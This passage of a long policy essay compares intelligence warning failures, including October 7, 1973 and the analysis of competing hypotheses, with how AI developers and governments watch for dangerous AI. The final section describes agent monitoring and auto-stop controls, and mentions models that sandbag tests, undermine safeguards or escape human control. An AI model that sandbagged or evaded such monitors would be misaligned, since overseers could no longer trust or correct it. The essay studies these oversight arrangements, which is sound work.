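A panel of experts under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 earlier inquiries. It concluded that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite" (JNS, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). In November 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). Zamir also appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to find out why the army had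 mishandled reports of Hamas's plans since 2018, a subject that the first investigations left out, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*. Numa was still at work in July 2026, when he said in public that "we did not understand Hamas" (Israel National News, 2026, *October 7th massacre*).

No inquiry as independent as the Agranat Commission has examined the politicians. Three years after the attack, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over who should appoint a commission's members.

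### Bad analysis, prejudice or politics?

The Turgeman panel concluded that Israel had the information and misread it, and this is well supported. But Bar-Joseph thinks the failure of 2023 was also a failure of collection, much more so than in 1973. Thousands of Hamas fighters prepared for the attack, and none of them reported it to Israel. The two failures are connected, because analysts who were sure that Hamas was quiet had little reason to ask for agents in its battalions. The shortage of agents left the officers who dismissed the plan with little other information to test it against.

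The signs were also spread across different groups. Unit 8200 had the plan, the lookouts had seen the drones and the replica post, and the Shin Bet knew about the SIM cards, which it reported to the army in WhatsApp messages. An officer who judged each report alone could call it training. This explains some of the confusion on the last night, but not the response in September, when V put the plan and the exercise together in one email and a senior officer still thought it fanciful.

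Many of the lookouts believe that officers ignored them because they were junior and female. Stein finds evidence that male officers belittled them. Bar-Joseph raises a more mundane possibility, citing testimony that the division registered their reports but that these got lost on the way up. Prejudice probably made it easier to disregard the women, but it can't explain the whole failure. The men who dismissed Jericho Wall in 2022 were rejecting a Hamas document, not the lookouts' reports, and the head of the devil's advocate office had no more success than the lookouts despite having rank and direct access to the top.

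Stein's own explanation is political. Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition, which took office in December 2022, depended on two far-right parties whose priority was settling the West Bank. A quiet Hamas suited them because it let them ignore Gaza and kept the Palestinians divided, which made a Palestinian state less likely. So ministers had no incentive to question the estimate that Hamas was deterred, whereas in 1973 Meir and Dayan had repeatedly pressed their generals about the risk of war. On the day of the October 2023 attack, by Stein's count, Israel had 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank and about 400 combat soldiers on the Gaza border.

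She does not claim that politics produced the estimate, which predates the coalition. Officers had dismissed Jericho Wall months before the coalition took office, and Haliva forecast five quiet years under the previous government. The intelligence chiefs were not trying to please Netanyahu either. Between March and July 2023 they sent him four letters, separate from the review office's four warnings, saying that Israel's internal conflict over his plan to weaken the courts was emboldening its enemies, as Israel Hayom's *IDF confirms Netanyahu got 4 strategic warnings prior to Oct 7* (2024) reports. Netanyahu dismissed the letters, which supports Stein's view of him, but Kuperwasser notes that they did not name Gaza as a possible source of attack.

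A more curious prime minister would have been told that Hamas was deterred. In June 2023 Kuperwasser published a paper urging Israel to disarm Gaza, and when he presented it to decision makers, they told him that every professional was convinced of this. Asking did not help Meir and Dayan in 1973, because Zeira misled them. Stein's argument therefore better explains where the army put its soldiers, and why ministers who received the review office's notes did not want to pursue them, than why the estimate was wrong. The generals also received the notes and ignored them, though they had no stake in the coalition's programme.

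### Why the dissent changed nothing

Kuperwasser says the office had been losing influence for years, mainly because its readers knew that its contrary estimates did not necessarily express its own opinion. One would expect this from the experiments on appointed critics. The office could then persuade readers only by its reasons, which in September 2023 concerned Saudi diplomacy and Palestinian politics, subjects on which another expert could easily disagree.

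V and the lookouts had the strongest evidence against the concept and sincerely believed that Hamas was preparing to attack, but they lacked the review office's access to the generals. If the office had put V's comparison of the plan and the exercise into its own notes, its readers would have had to explain, three months before the attack, why Hamas was rehearsing an operation they thought impossible. It is not publicly known whether the office knew of her work. V could also have written a "different opinion" memo, which Kuperwasser thinks would have reached senior officers and forced them to respond. She sent her warnings to a small circle instead, and nobody in the service published such a memo before the attack.

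In 1973 many people inside military intelligence had doubts, and Zeira overrode them. In 2023 most of the directorate was wrong, Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day*, and he called this "intolerable conformity". An appointed critic in such a service has few allies, and nobody had to answer the devil's advocate office in writing.

Stein concludes that devil's advocates "have failed again and again". One disaster isn't enough evidence for that, because an estimate that such an office quietly corrected would not make headlines. The October 2023 attack does show that an office can have a mandate, direct access to the country's leaders and two weeks before an attack, and still change nothing. Kuperwasser lists two other techniques that might have helped. Military intelligence did not use a red team to think through Hamas's options from Hamas's point of view. Its analysts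 occasionally used the analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores each piece of evidence against several explanations, but they had already ruled out a large ground attack from Gaza.

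## Does the analysis of competing hypotheses work, and what works better?

Kuperwasser thought that the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) might have helped Israel in 2023. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who wrote that mind-sets are unavoidable, designed it to keep analysts from settling on one story too early. After the September 11 attacks and the failure over Iraq, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques like it, and both American and British manuals recommend ACH. Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, that Heuer's work "remains widely influential today". But in most experiments, people who used ACH judged no more accurately than people who didn't. Simpler methods, such as averaging several people's estimates, have a better record.

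### Heuer's method

Heuer sets out eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, another chapter of his 1999 book. Analysts first come up with possible hypotheses, ideally in a group with different perspectives, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. They then list the important evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Next they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis.

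Next, analysts delete any item of evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it can't help them choose. They then try to disprove each hypothesis. In the usual scoring, an item that conflicts with a hypothesis scores −1, or −2 if the conflict is severe, and an item that supports it scores 0. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Analysts then check whether the result depends on one or two items that might be wrong, report on all the hypotheses instead of only the favourite, and list future events that would change their minds.

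Heuer deliberately left out supporting evidence because analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and gather facts that fit it, even though most facts fit several explanations. Fifty reports of troops on a border don't show that an exercise is under way, because an army preparing to attack would produce the same reports. One report that an exercise can't explain is more informative. Similarly, the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

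Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) object in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that Popper was writing about universal claims. Intelligence analysts usually ask about a particular event, such as whether one country is about to invade another, and a single fact rarely rules that out. The scoring can also give odd results because it counts only conflicting evidence. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly conflicts with it, while its rival has almost no support and one mild conflict. An analyst who follows the rules must prefer the rival, which scores −1 against −2.

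### The border as a matrix

Suppose analysts watching the neighbour's army initially put the chance of an exercise at 90%, a bluff at 8% and an attack at 2%. Troops mass on the border. Then the neighbour's foreign ally flies home the families of its military advisers, as the Soviet Union did in October 1973. The table shows how likely the analysts think each sign would be under each hypothesis, the scores they would enter under ACH, and the probabilities that follow from Bayes' theorem.

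| | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of massed troops | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the evacuation | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| ACH score for the troops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACH score for the evacuation | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| ACH total | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability after both signs (rounded) | 36% | 29% | 36% |

The troops fit all three hypotheses, so they don't affect the scores, and the analysts remove this evidence. The evacuation is very hard to explain as part of an exercise and awkward to explain as a bluff. Attack therefore ranks first, because no evidence counts against it.

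Out of 10,000 occasions on which analysts face this question, about 9,000 will be exercises, 800 bluffs and 200 attacks. If the two signs are independent under each hypothesis, both will appear in 1% of the exercises, 9% of the bluffs and 45% of the attacks. That makes 90 exercises, 72 bluffs and 90 attacks. When both signs appear, an attack is therefore as likely as an exercise, but its probability is still only about 36% (90 of 252).

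The two answers differ mostly because ACH doesn't account for the starting probabilities. If the three hypotheses had been equally likely at the outset, the probability of an attack given the same evidence would have been 82%, and the ACH ranking would have been a good guide. But exercises were 45 times as likely as attacks before considering the evidence.

ACH also ignores much of the strength of the evidence. The evacuation scores −2 against an exercise whether it would accompany one exercise in 50 or one in 500, yet the chance of an attack would be 36% in the first case and 53% in the second. Deleting the troops also loses information, because they are nearly twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise. Without them, the chance of an attack would be only 28%. A leader who hears that attack "ranks first" can't tell whether the analysts mean 28% or 82%, so she can't weigh the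 chance of an attack against the drawbacks of mobilising.

In this example the method leans towards alarm, which might help avoid another surprise attack like the one in October 1973. But because it counts only evidence against a hypothesis, it will also favour any hypothesis too vague for evidence to contradict. In Iraq, a failed search was consistent both with Saddam having hidden his weapons well and with him having none, so an analyst using the matrix might have deleted every failed search as useless instead of counting it as weak evidence that he had none.

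The matrix might not have saved the Israelis in 1973 either. Their analysts would have entered Egypt's lack of long-range bombers as strong evidence against an attack, and the result would have supported their assumption that Egypt would not attack without such bombers. They would have reached a different answer only if someone had doubted that assumption before filling in the matrix.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

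In a January 2000 paper, Air Force sergeant Robert Folker compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Later researchers who tested ACH on problems with a calculable right answer did not find these advantages.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami recruited 50 British intelligence analysts who were about to take a training course and had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to learn ACH before the experiment and use it, and the other half to learn it afterwards. Each analyst read about a captive from an invented region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language, and which of those traits the captive had.

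If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the captive a 46% chance of belonging to the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the largest. Analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for analysts who did not use it and 33 expected from random guessing. The worse result with ACH could be due to chance, but the likely range for its true effect ran from improving accuracy by 2 points to worsening it by 11, so a large benefit is improbable.

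Many of the analysts' probabilities were also incoherent. The captive belonged to exactly one of four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 154% on average without ACH and 177% with it.

ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. The researchers asked the analysts how useful each trait was, and compared their ratings with a mathematical measure of how much each trait helped to identify the tribe. The correlation was 0.68 for the analysts who used ACH and 0.17 for the others. So Heuer's instruction to think about diagnostic evidence had an effect, but the ACH users who were better at judging the traits could still fail to combine the evidence properly, and their final judgments were no more accurate.

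A second paper, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), examined what the same 50 people wrote while they worked. In the ACH group, 36% chose the correct tribe, against 33% of the others. Only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the analysts who had no special method. Ignoring those shares is the fault in the border example, and here it seems to have come from the training. The procedure did not mention the tribes' sizes, which analysts might otherwise have remembered to consider.

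A defender of ACH could reply that hardly anyone in the experiment used it correctly. Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. In the untrained group, 14 members drew the standard ACH matrix without prompting, so the experiment compared an imperfect ACH with an improvised version of it. This makes it a poor test of the theory behind ACH. It is still a reasonable test of the training, because the trained analysts had the instructions in front of them and a working office is unlikely to follow them more faithfully.

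### Messier evidence

Real evidence rarely comes as a list of percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts, to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Each suspect's file contained reports from two informants, rated for the reliability of the source and the credibility of the claim, and a background check that used words such as "likely". Participants had first said what probability they attached to each word and rating, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude from their own reading of the evidence.

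Suppose a background check says a suspect is likely to be a street artist, an informant of unknown reliability agrees, and a completely reliable informant says he is in a gang. Someone who reads those three items as 75%, 55% and 95% should conclude there is an 84% chance he is in a gang. Participants in both groups were far too cautious. Their own readings implied answers averaging 33 points away from 50–50, but their actual answers averaged only 13 points away. ACH did not help. The files came in mirror-image pairs, and the same person's answers to a pair differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, so ACH may have made people slightly less consistent.

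The ACH users also gave weight to useless evidence. If a participant considered an informant no better than a coin toss, that informant's report should not have affected the scores. But such reports got about a third of the weight of a perfectly reliable one, always in favour of whatever the informant had claimed. An analyst who scores ten worthless rumours that agree will therefore see what looks like strong evidence.

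Repetition causes a similar problem, because a matrix with a row for each report makes it easy for an analyst to count the same fact twice. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that ACH did not help people handle overlapping evidence. Participants tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were separate, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

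Martha Whitesmith of King's College London tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) or the tendency to give too much weight to information because of the order in which it arrives. Her groups were small, so she could have missed a modest benefit. The possibility that a source was lying affected how people judged the evidence more than anything else she measured.

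### Do analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to cure?

Heuer assumed that analysts left to themselves look for confirmation. Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested this in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) by giving 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets problems in which each way of weighing the evidence led to a different choice. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on conflicting evidence alone, as ACH requires.

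The researchers then changed how credible the evidence was, in a way that should have reversed the answer. Almost everyone who weighed both supporting and conflicting evidence changed their mind, but only a third of the nine people who counted just the conflicting evidence did. That figure is rough because the group was so small, but it gives some reason to worry about telling analysts to ignore supporting evidence.

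The same paper tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university students and staff. Most of those who saw the standard layout, with hypotheses across the top, relied on supporting evidence alone. When each hypothesis had its own row instead, most participants took account of conflicting evidence. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence on one hypothesis. An office that wants to use the matrix could easily make this change, though nobody has yet repeated the result.

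Like the experiments on dissent, these are limited because their participants had no stake in any of the answers. Analysts who have publicly defended a judgment may well look harder for confirmation. A 2008 experiment came a little closer to this problem by showing participants evidence that first favoured one hypothesis and then shifted towards another. ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced ones, who had shown less of it to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it justifies little more than trying ACH with beginners.

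### The record and the list

Supporters of ACH also value it for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as the audit trail it leaves. A reviewer can see in the matrix which evidence an analyst considered and find the cell where two colleagues disagree.

Dhami and her colleagues tested part of this defence by reading the written work of the 50 British analysts, and the results were discouraging. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently, and only 64% of them reached a final conclusion that matched their own revised matrix. All 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning was clear enough to check reached conclusions that matched it. When an analyst's matrix and conclusion don't match, a reviewer who reads the matrix isn't seeing the reasoning behind the conclusion.

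It would be more useful to know whether reviewers find more mistakes when they have a matrix to look at, but nobody has tested this. They might, even if the matrix is imperfect. But a record doesn't have to be a matrix. The likelihoods that CIA analysts wrote down during the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 also showed where they disagreed, and by how much.

The other defence of ACH is that it makes analysts consider more possibilities. This would matter a great deal, because the later steps can't identify the true hypothesis if it isn't on the list. The main experiments didn't test this, since they supplied the hypotheses in advance. Two small studies of 27 junior engineers counted how many hypotheses people came up with, and ACH users did not consistently produce more than people using two other techniques. But those techniques were not designed for testing hypotheses, and some of the comparison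 group already knew ACH.

The mix of analysts may matter more than the matrix they fill in. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), nine groups of three students worked on an investigation with a shared computer version of ACH. Groups that began with similar beliefs showed more bias than groups that began with different ones, although both had the same matrix. Heuer's first step, which asks for analysts with different perspectives, may therefore be the most valuable part of his method, and an office could adopt it without the other steps.

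### Correcting and averaging

The British experiment also produced an easier way to improve estimates. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted the analysts' probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100%. If someone gave the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, the researchers subtracted five points from each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This takes seconds and needs no training, and it cut the average error from 23 points to 15.

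They then averaged the corrected estimates of several analysts, and with all 50 the error fell to 9 points. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts, and each analyst added after the third made no clear difference. Averaging works because analysts err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel out. Karvetski and his colleagues also found large gains from correcting and averaging in their own experiment, where neither ACH nor a step-by-step version of Bayes' theorem improved accuracy.

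The gains are less impressive when compared with simple guesses. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, and a typical analyst did no better even after correction. Using only the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost matching the averaged estimate of 50 trained analysts. However, the population shares would have put the wrong tribe first, while the averaged estimates ranked the tribes steadily better as more analysts joined. A warning office should therefore write down how often the kind of event it is assessing happens before it does anything more elaborate.

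Although Bayes' theorem defines the right answer, a guided version of it did not help. Guidance can organise the multiplication, but analysts still have to supply sound likelihoods and notice when two items of evidence are really one. A different kind of teaching has shown more promise. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, 43 intelligence analysts learned to picture a problem as a tree of counts, much like the 10,000 occasions on the border. The share who always chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% afterwards. The lesson made their judgments more coherent, but this does not show that it improves forecasts of real events.

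Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everybody shares, so the five Israeli bodies that misjudged Gaza in 2023 would have produced a misleading average. It also doesn't combine what different analysts know. Suppose one analyst on the border knows only about the cancelled leave and another only about the live ammunition. Each puts the chance of an attack at about 9%, so the average is about 9%, although the two signs together justify 34%. Statisticians sometimes correct for this by pushing an average away from 50%, but here that would lower the estimate further, and the analysts would still need to tell each other what they know.

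### Forecasting tournaments

For a long time nobody could say whether any of this mattered for real forecasts, because intelligence agencies did not record how accurate theirs were. In the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to forecast events up to five years away, such as whether apartheid would end without violence. They had trouble beating simple statistical rules or even chance. In 2011 a report for America's National Academy of Sciences urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, then paid teams of researchers to compete at forecasting world events.

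The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited volunteers, asked them for probabilities on questions that would have a clear answer within months, and let them revise their estimates as news came in. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events over two years. The consistently better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they updated their estimates more often. Forecasters who were trained in probability, or who worked in teams that shared information and argued over their reasons, were also more accurate.

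The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. Lower scores are better. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects to score 0.21 on average by saying so, 0.25 by saying 10% and 0.30 by saying the event can't happen. An analyst who shades estimates to please a minister will therefore get worse scores over time.

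According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training in each of the four years of the tournaments. Practice and mental ability also helped, largely independently of the training. One of the training's main lessons was to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such an event occurs. This gives a starting probability, which ACH leaves out. The improvement was modest, but larger than any shown for ACH.

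*Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, by Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, recommended that intelligence agencies adopt these methods and use numerical probabilities where possible. There is less evidence from inside the agencies. A prediction market in which American intelligence staff bet on future events seemed to forecast more accurately than the agencies' written reports. But the reports mostly expressed probabilities in words, so somebody had to guess what numbers the writers had meant, and the comparison is only as reliable as those guesses.

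Scoring forecasts might not have helped Israel in time in 1973. Suppose again that military intelligence put the chance of war at 2% in both May and October, and that a worried rival put it at 30% both times. On the Brier score, where lower is better, military intelligence would have scored almost zero in May and 0.96 in October, when war came. The rival would have scored 0.09 and 0.49. The rival would have had the better average, 0.29 to 0.48, but only after the war had begun. With six quiet crises for every war, military intelligence would have had the better average despite missing the war, because the Brier score does not reflect how much worse it is to miss a war than to mobilise for nothing.

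Disasters are too rare for a warning office to learn quickly who predicts them well. The office can partly solve this by scoring forecasts of smaller events that come up every week, such as whether a neighbouring country will call up reserves by Friday. Analysts who are often surprised by these events probably misunderstand that country, and their managers would find this out before a war started. Nobody knows whether people who forecast ordinary events well are also good at foreseeing a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

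### Contrasting narratives

A forecasting tournament also depends on someone thinking to ask the right questions. A tournament in the summer of 1973 might have asked whether Egypt would launch a total war, and the forecasters who said no would have been right. Few people would have thought to ask about a limited crossing of the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles.

Peter de Werd, a Dutch intelligence scholar who worked on the 2024 experiments, has proposed a method that starts at an earlier stage of analysis. In analysis by contrasting narratives, analysts study how different parties, including their own government, describe the same conflict in speeches, documents and interviews. They ask what each party says the threat is, who is to blame for it and what must be done, then trace how the accounts change in response to one another. The method draws on a school of political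 science that studies how leaders persuade an audience to treat something as an emergency. De Werd's book *US Intelligence and Al Qaeda* (2020) applies it to the United States and al-Qaeda in the years before the September 11 attacks.

In the border example, analysts would compare their own ministry's account with the neighbour's. Their ministry describes a cautious power that holds military exercises every autumn, while the neighbour's newspapers might say that it has lost a valley that belongs to it and that time is running out. Neither account is evidence of troop movements, but the neighbour's would suggest a hypothesis that the ministry's had left out, the seizure of a single valley. In 1973, such a comparison would have made Israeli analysts take more seriously Sadat's repeated public promises to fight. It might also have led them to ask what he could gain from a war he did not expect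 to win.

The method can mislead analysts, because a government's public story may be propaganda, and Hamas encouraged a false one. It also doesn't estimate how likely any narrative is, so an office would still need starting probabilities and forecasts. Nobody appears to have tested it in a controlled experiment. A study of al-Qaeda before 2001 can show that the method produces an interesting history, but its author already knew the outcome.

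A fair test would be simple to design. Researchers could disguise the files from an old crisis, give them to two groups of analysts, teach one group to contrast the parties' narratives, and count how many in each group listed the event that followed. If 20% did so without the method and 40% did so with it, the researchers would need about 80 analysts in each group, or 160 in total, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many as took part in the British test of ACH.

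## Who watches for dangerous AI developments, and what are they set up to see?

Most of the people watching for dangerous AI work for the companies that build it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model for dangerous abilities and monitor how it behaves. Governments run a few testing institutes and have begun to pass reporting laws, but they get most of their information from the developers. Each of these watchers works from a short list of dangers, as the National Indications Center did in the Cold War.

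The most common tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. A threshold works like an indicator, except that somebody usually has to look for the sign. Satellite photographs show an army massing on a border, but nobody may learn that a model can help design a weapon until somebody tests it for that. Developers also monitor agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a computer to carry out a task over many steps. The table shows who was watching in late 2026, what triggered a warning and who then had to act.

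| Who watches | What triggers a warning | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model crosses one of four thresholds, or a risk report falls due (every three to six months) | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level, or a monitor flags what an agent is doing | Company leaders for the levels, staff on call for the monitor |
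| Google DeepMind | A model nears a "critical capability level" | Google's internal review bodies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Its own tests of models that companies agree to share | Nobody, since it can only advise |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Its own tests, also by agreement | Nobody, since it can only advise |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the report but has no duty to intervene |
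| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A similar incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives the report |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, which the developer must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer, and the European Commission can demand fixes or a recall |

### The developers' lists

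Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names the dangers they test for. All three frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research, but they differ on the other dangers they name.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
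| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that works against its operators | Yes | Under study only | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | Removed in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

The most precise of Anthropic's four thresholds is the one for automated research. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate equals two normal years, an 81-fold gain.

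Even a precise threshold leaves a lot to judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that determining it had not met an earlier version of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In a securities filing that November, the company said it had met the current version, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Including expectations is sensible, because a system that waited to observe the doubling would warn late. But Anthropic forms those expectations itself, and it also writes the threshold and decides when to change it. The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

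Anthropic also commits to less than it used to when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has presented its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but a warning now leads to a written argument about risk, and the chief executive decides whether the argument is good enough.

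OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its Critical level for cyberattacks covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level.

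OpenAI had not fully prepared for that moment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI worked out much of its response in the summer of 2026. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise the framework.

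### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI dropped this category in April 2025 and now handles the problem through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if people could use the model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm.

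OpenAI's criteria help explain its choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Mass persuasion fits these criteria badly, because it would probably work slowly and leave no single event to trace back to a model. Requiring measurability is practical, since a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But it also produces the streetlight effect that Bar described in Israeli intelligence. A danger can be dropped from the list because the tests for it are poor, which is a reason to build better tests.

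OpenAI reduces this problem with a second list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes "research categories" for dangers the company wants to understand better, such as a model that deliberately does badly on tests or one that undermines its own safeguards. Researchers study these dangers, but a research category triggers none of the duties that come with a tracked category.

A company can notice a danger even when it has no threshold for it. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet it withheld its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Its staff evidently looked for dangers beyond the list of thresholds, but nothing in the list required them to, and a rushed team would find this the easiest work to skip.

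### Watching agents at work

A threshold concerns what a model could do, but OpenAI also monitors what its agents are doing. In August 2026 it described a much stricter monitoring system than its previous one. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

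If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, OpenAI staff must stop the work if they have only a plausible innocent explanation for a warning sign. Israeli military intelligence did nearly the opposite in October 1973, when it treated such an explanation as enough to set a sign aside. OpenAI can follow the rule because pausing an agent is far less disruptive than mobilising an army. The monitoring takes more resources, using about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

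By November OpenAI had automated some of its safety decisions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training runs that have no internet connection and stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides such safeguards between research, internal use and public release.

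The monitors also have a list of behaviors to look for. They are well suited to catching an agent that steals data or attacks a computer, but an agent that gave slightly slanted advice to thousands of employees would probably do nothing on the list.

Outsiders also can't easily check how much effort a company puts into watching for dangerous developments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend, with six reports from the previous six months. These disclosures give outsiders something to study, but OpenAI decides which cases they see.

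### What governments can see

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo from spring 2026, Rosen and Covino think these agreements cover only models that companies intend to release, although the most capable models often stay inside the companies. They want Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and at least $84 million a year, and the White House to extend its testing to loss of control and automated AI research.

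Britain's AI Security Institute has a wider remit. Besides weapons and hacking, it studies whether models could escape human control and how well developers' safeguards hold up. It also relies on developers' cooperation, and it cannot block a release.

The White House came close to a stronger system in 2026. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (Easterly, 2026) reports that President Trump was due to sign an order asking companies to send new models to the government for review before release. He scrapped it hours beforehand because he worried it would hold back the industry, then signed a similar order with a shorter review in early June. Agencies had until 1 August to design the review. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Lieu) quotes a White House official saying the agencies had met the deadline, but notes that the government had not published the text. Without it,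 outsiders can't tell which dangers the reviewers look for or what happens if they find one.

The order did not settle whether testing should be compulsory. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still asking the administration to mandate federal standards and independent tests (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

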